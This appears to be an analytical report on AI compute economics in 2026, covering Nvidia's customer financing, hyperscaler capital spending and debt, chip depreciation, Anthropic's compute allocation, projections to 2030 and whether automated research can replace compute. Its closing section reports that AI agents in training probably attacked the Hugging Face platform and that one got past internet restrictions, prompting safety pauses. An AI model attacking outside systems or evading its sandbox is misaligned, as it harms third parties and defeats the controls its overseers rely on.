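Nvidia replied in August that compute, not demand, was limiting its customers' growth, according to Fortune (2026). Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, has since said that some AI developers and neoclouds are growing faster than their finances and credit history can support (洪, in *AI央行CEO回任*). Banks are slow to lend to such companies, even those with plenty of customers. Nvidia knows the industry better than a bank, so its support could pay for computing capacity that people use.

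The best way to settle the argument would be to count the money that comes from outside this circle of companies. If businesses and consumers pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips, Nvidia's help in buying them doesn't matter much. OpenAI's stalled revenue is the strongest recent evidence for the critics. Anthropic's revenue is still growing, though more slowly than before.

Rental prices indicate demand for chips already in operation, and renewal prices for old GPUs have been rising. IREN says it renewed a contract for H100s at double the original price. The customer was an AI developer, so the price shows that the developer needed compute, but not that its own customers will cover the cost.

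Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products in its latest quarter to hyperscalers, which don't need its help to buy them. That was 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Sales to neoclouds and other businesses grew by 195%, to $47.5 billion. Nvidia's support may explain some of that faster growth, but its business would have boomed on sales to hyperscalers alone.

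Seeing how sales respond when Nvidia cuts its support would be a more direct test. Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in the same quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, while Nvidia's sales kept rising. That fits Nvidia's account, but the cut was too small to prove much.

Supplier money probably adds little to total chip sales in 2026, because factories already can't keep up with orders. It mainly changes who gets the chips. The charge will become more serious if the shortage ends, since Nvidia could then be paying for orders that nobody else would place. Nvidia has also committed $390 billion to buy memory and other supplies, with about $118 billion of it due after January 2028. The 洪 column cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that spending on AI accelerators will drop by 28% in 2028.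 If that's right, Nvidia could have too few customers for the memory it has agreed to buy.

### Capital spending and debt

The four largest buyers spent $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports the spending and the companies' latest plans. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending.

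| Company | Third-quarter capital spending | Plan for 2026 | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | $720–740 billion | about −$26 billion |

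Finance.ua gives a lower total of $207 billion because it uses $75.8 billion for Amazon. The difference is probably equipment Amazon obtained through finance leases.

The four companies plan to spend about three-quarters more in 2026 than they did in 2025. Bank of America thinks hyperscalers could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available from their businesses, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. To cover the difference, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

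Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. The first four spent more than $515 billion on capital equipment over the same period, so most of the money came from sources other than bonds. Alphabet expanded a share sale to about $85 billion in June, and Meta is seeking to raise a record $97.5 billion by selling shares. The companies' future obligations are also growing. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, and Meta has promised to spend about $825 billion, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

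Neoclouds are much more financially vulnerable. CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter and plans $37–39 billion of capital spending in 2026. IREN has been paying 6% to 9.5% interest on its GPU loans. Its net debt has risen from $216 million to $4.43 billion, and its shares recently fell 42% in a month. St. Amant and colleagues warn that investors may be close to the limit of the risk they will accept. If they reach it, lenders would charge all borrowers more, and companies like these would be affected first.

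### How fast the chips lose value

A company doesn't subtract the full cost of a chip from its profit in the year it buys it. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call depreciation:

yearly depreciation = purchase cost ÷ useful life

Alphabet generally depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years. In the third quarter, it spent up to $33 billion on such equipment, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. Depreciation on that quarter's purchases reduces profit by about $5.6 billion a year. If the equipment were useful for only four years, the reduction would be $8.4 billion a year, or $2.8 billion more.

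The right lifetime to assume for a chip depends on whether chips remain scarce. H100s still earn good money after about four years, which supports the lifetime Alphabet assumes. But if new chips became plentiful, owners with limited electricity would have a strong reason to replace old ones.

A company that borrowed to buy chips can fail if their value falls. Suppose a neocloud buys $20 billion of GPUs with a $16 billion loan, which it repays in five equal annual installments. After three years it still owes $6.4 billion. If its main customer then leaves and the chips would sell for 40% of their original price, or $8 billion, the lender can recover everything it is owed. If a glut has cut their price to 20% of the original, or $4 billion, the lender loses $2.4 billion and the shareholders probably lose everything.

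### Who would lose if OpenAI failed

Oracle could lose the most revenue if OpenAI stopped paying. It would still have the data centres and many of the chips, but a slump that caused OpenAI to fail would also make new tenants hard to find, and Oracle would still owe interest on its debts.

Nvidia would lose a major customer and its shares in OpenAI would lose value, which Kisner calls being "double exposed". The Ohio guarantee would add a third loss, which could be very large after 2028. Nvidia could probably survive it, because it made $65 billion of profit in its latest quarter, but a slump in AI would cut its profits just when the guarantee came due.

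Cerebras would lose a contract many times larger than its past sales, and it might still have to repay the $1 billion it borrowed from OpenAI. CoreWeave would lose up to a sixth of its backlog. If that left CoreWeave unable to pay its rent, its landlord, Core Scientific, would lose most of its income, despite having no contract with OpenAI.

Investors seem to judge the risks similarly. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, Microsoft's shares fell 3.7%, Oracle's 9.4%, CoreWeave's 12.2% and Cerebras's 17.7%. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI is more than ten times as large as CoreWeave's or Cerebras's, but Microsoft has many other customers and has cash left after its capital spending.

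## How far a shortage of compute slows AI development

An AI company that runs short of compute can limit how much customers use its models, raise prices, delay products or take chips from research. Usage limits and higher prices mostly reduce current sales, while taking chips from research slows development of the company's next model.

### What companies cut first

Developers short of compute lose the least revenue by restricting free users, who pay nothing. In November 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave its free users a daily limit, which some reached in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). It also cut the longest message they could send to about 40,000 characters. Both that article and TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) report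 that DeepSeek cited a lack of capacity.

Paying customers have run into tighter limits too. A subscriber to Google's AI Ultra plan calculated that its weekly allowance fell from about 2,200 units of use to 1,300 after 1 December, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*. If the subscription price didn't change, each unit became 69% more expensive. The figures are one user's measurements, and Google hadn't explained the change when TechRadar reported it.

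A usage limit doesn't prove that chips are scarce, because a company may also restrict a product that costs too much to run. Elon Musk said he had restricted Grok Bot, an AI agent, because serving it cost too much "relative to revenue" (TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*). But scarcity can itself make a product too expensive to offer, even for a company with plenty of chips, because the company could rent those chips to others instead. SpaceX can rent out a GPU for as much as the $11.46 an hour that Google pays, so a GPU running Grok Bot has to earn about that much to be worth keeping there.

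Delayed products are harder to trace to a shortage of compute, because companies seldom have to explain delays. Companies also usually keep secret how they divide compute between research and serving users, but Anthropic had to publish enough in its prospectus for outsiders to estimate its split.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. The table gives the estimates that Tom's Hardware made from the prospectus.

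| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

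Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). So the shortage its customers faced was partly Anthropic's choice. If it had moved a tenth of its training, research and internal compute to serving customers, it could have spent 25% more on that. It evidently expected the research to be worth more than the extra sales.

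The shortage of compute seems to have held back Anthropic's sales more than its research. Its spending on training, research and internal use rose almost fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold. Research probably would have grown even faster with unlimited chips, but it was not severely short of them.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Scarcity could explain part of this rise, because a company with too few chips serves the customers who pay most. But revenue per dollar would also rise if Anthropic's software needed fewer chips for each answer, or if better models attracted customers to capacity it had already bought. The ratio is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, including compute used for research that earns nothing yet, so it can't show how much revenue one more dollar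 of compute would have brought in. That additional revenue determines how scarce compute is.

In the third quarter, compute spending grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. This is a partial test of whether a lack of compute was the only limit on sales. If it was, and customers got the usual share of the extra compute, revenue should have grown about as fast as capacity. But some of the extra spending went on higher prices for short-term compute, so capacity grew by less than 77% and the result isn't conclusive.

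Demand may also have weakened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that customers already have nearly as much of Anthropic's products as they want. Thezvi instead blames slower growth on several unpopular models, a strong competing model from OpenAI and perhaps the season, and expects it to recover. Anthropic expects to use even more short-term compute soon, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). A company with spare chips would have little reason to pay short-term prices, so Anthropic is probably still short of compute.

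Even a large shortage of compute may cause only a modest delay while supply is growing quickly. The capacity of the largest data centres doubles every seven months. If a developer's supply grows at that rate but is always half of what the developer wants, the developer is seven months behind where it would like to be. It falls further behind only if its supply grows more slowly than the amount it wants.

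### Projections to 2030

Developers have increased the compute used for the largest training runs about fivefold a year. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues calculate that another five years at that rate would increase compute roughly 3,000-fold. They project that the largest runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. The 2025 edition of the report projected 1 to 5 gigawatts.

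Bengio and colleagues judge that neither energy nor chip production is likely to stop the current growth in training compute before 2030. They think American power projects can support training runs of around 10 gigawatts, partly by connecting data centres in different regions. They expect that by 2030 chip production will allow 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Current growth would require only 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by then.

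Their judgement assumes that companies will keep investing, that factories and power suppliers can expand in time, and that a leading developer can obtain a large share of the world's chips. They cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10% and 40% of all data centre AI chips at any given time.

Construction in 2026 has mostly supported the projection for power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found no public record of a campus above one gigawatt in early 2025, and the New Carlisle site now draws about 1.24 gigawatts, including cooling. The largest site's power has been doubling every ten months. It would have to double only about every 29 months to reach 4 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or about every 13 months to reach 16 gigawatts.

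That pace will be hard to keep up. Turbine makers have sold most of their production into the 2030s, and PJM's grid is already short of power stations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system would need about 9 gigawatts in 2030, but warned of severe difficulties with permits and equipment. A developer can spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. No single site then has to supply all the power, though the total needed is the same.

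Developers will probably have to combine sites. If the largest site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year, while the compute used in training runs grows fivefold. After four years the gap would be more than fivefold, and developers would have to close it by using several sites, training for longer or keeping their chips busier.

The assumption about chips looks weaker than it did in February. Memory makers expect shortages for several more years, and more companies are competing for the same accelerators. Although one developer could own 40% of the world's AI chips, three could not each own that much. The tenfold margin allows for some of this competition, so chip supply could still be enough for one very large run in 2030, but not enough for other developers to match it.

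Investment is still growing quickly, but the four largest buyers' combined free cash flow has turned negative and the cost of training keeps rising. Renting ten gigawatts of computing capacity for three months would cost about $27.5 billion at the late-2025 rate of $11 billion per gigawatt per year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that current training runs cost around $500 million and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. They also note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the extra compute had improved it about as much as expected, so a better model doesn't always earn back its cost.

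Based on evidence from 2026, a 4-gigawatt training run by 2030 looks likely if investment continues, but a 16-gigawatt run looks doubtful. Both projections are about what suppliers could support, but a developer might choose a smaller run if it could earn tens of billions of dollars by using the same chips to serve customers.

### What slower growth would do to AI capabilities

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They measured progress by "time horizon", a metric from the AI testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

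In their model, compute lengthens the time horizon in two ways. Developers can train larger models, and they can run more experiments to find better algorithms, which make each unit of training compute go further. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research and development compute, the result is a simple rule:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

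If compute doubles half as many times per year, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a month of work, about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That would take 8.6 years instead of 4.3.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated past compute growth from OpenAI's spending between 2018 and 2025. For future growth, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as reported by The Information. These forecasts imply the slowdown from about 2028 mentioned earlier. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate.

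| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, completed half the time | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, completed half the time | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| Month-long tasks, completed 80% of the time | 7 years |

The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown begins.

The rule works only if each tenfold increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A tenfold increase in compute lengthened the time horizon about 2.8-fold, and the relationship was similar in both families. The gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. When they allowed for this slight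 decline, the forecast delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

The model's most disputed assumption is that only experiments improve algorithms. Including human researchers as a factor changes the result very little. If compute growth halved but hiring continued as before, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could change the result much more, but the model excludes them by design.

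The historical evidence also doesn't prove that compute caused AI progress. Compute and time horizons both grew exponentially, but so did spending, staff and many other things in the industry.

More recent measurements fit the rule less well. METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The rule could explain this only if compute growth had also more than doubled, but the capacity of the largest data centres has grown much more slowly than that. One possible reason is that developers now improve results by letting models compute for longer before they answer. Whitfill and colleagues counted only research and development compute, which excludes this.

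Their spending forecasts are also out of date. OpenAI has since signed contracts for about $730 billion of compute, but its revenue is below target, so its spending could be higher or lower than forecast. The dates in the forecast are therefore unreliable. The more useful result is that a lasting fall in compute growth could delay the hardest capabilities by years if nothing else replaces the missing compute.

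### Can algorithms or automated researchers replace compute?

A better algorithm lets a developer get the same performance from fewer chips. Bengio and colleagues report that algorithms have become two to six times as efficient each year. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer with a fixed supply of chips could, after two years, train a model as if it had nine times as many.

Developers usually have to test new algorithms in experiments, which already take more compute than final training runs. A shortage of compute can therefore slow improvements in algorithms as well. Researchers might compensate by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones, but how much that helps depends on how easily research effort can replace compute.

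Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

R = (γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

R is research output, K is compute for research and L is the labour of researchers, human or automated. The share γ sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. In the extreme case where σ is zero, the smallest input sets the total, which is the rule used earlier for chips, buildings and power.

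Suppose compute and labour have equal weight (γ = 0.5) and both start at 1, and a company then gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute. If labour can easily replace compute (σ = 2, so ρ = 0.5), the company's output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times the original. If labour is a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1), output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or 1.8 times the original.

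| Compute | Research labour | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the company has half as much compute as before and ten times as much labour. Its research output is nearly four times what it was if substitution is high, but slightly less than it was if substitution is low.

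When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can raise output above 1 ÷ γ, which is 2 in this example. If compute had a weight of only 0.1, the ceiling would be 10. So even if compute is hard to replace, automated researchers could speed up research a great deal before reaching the limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared compute per employee with the price of compute relative to wages, and got two contradictory estimates.

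The first version counted all research compute equally and estimated σ at 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. This suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its latest models. These experiments take more compute as models grow, so a company may need a larger supply just to run the same number. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

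The second version is closer to how frontier research works if small experiments are a poor guide to large models, but its estimate has less support from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Fixing the ratio also meant that the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs they were studying, couldn't vary in their data. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

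The one-third figure also conflicts with other evidence. It implies that training took three-quarters of research and development compute, while Ostrovsky reports estimates of less than a quarter. Whitfill himself used a tenth in one version of the later time-horizon forecast. The wrong figure would have little effect on the first estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but both estimates are unreliable if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

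The value of σ matters most for the idea of a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, this can happen only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which they consider implausible. If σ is above 1, it can happen as long as the growing number of automated researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

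Automated researchers also run on accelerators, so a developer that replaces people with AI has fewer chips left for experiments or customers. Better algorithms let it run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could then improve the algorithms further.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating. The extra gains would soon fade if each 10% improvement in AI led to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, but they would keep growing if each improvement led to a larger one. The paper concludes from a rough calculation with existing data that the feedback currently fades but appears to be getting stronger.

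Human work could also remain a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. Cheaper AI labour helps with the tasks AI can already do, but people still have to do the rest. Developers would then need more capable AI, not just more copies of present models. The paper leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so developers could be limited by both human work and compute.

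Automated research has produced some early results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, reduced the training time of large language models by 1%. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic was buying expensive short-term compute in the same quarter. More AI labour hasn't yet reduced the company's need for chips, and may have increased it.

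### Pauses for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 for reasons unrelated to compute. OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks in August, after finding that its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.) OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

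OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got past internet restrictions during training. More chips wouldn't have restarted any of these runs, because the companies were waiting for better safeguards. Both companies were still short of compute for other work during those weeks.

The August pauses lasted only weeks, compared with the years of delay in the time-horizon forecast. Longer pauses would put a company acting alone at a disadvantage, because its competitors could continue. Thezvi takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators even if others don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.
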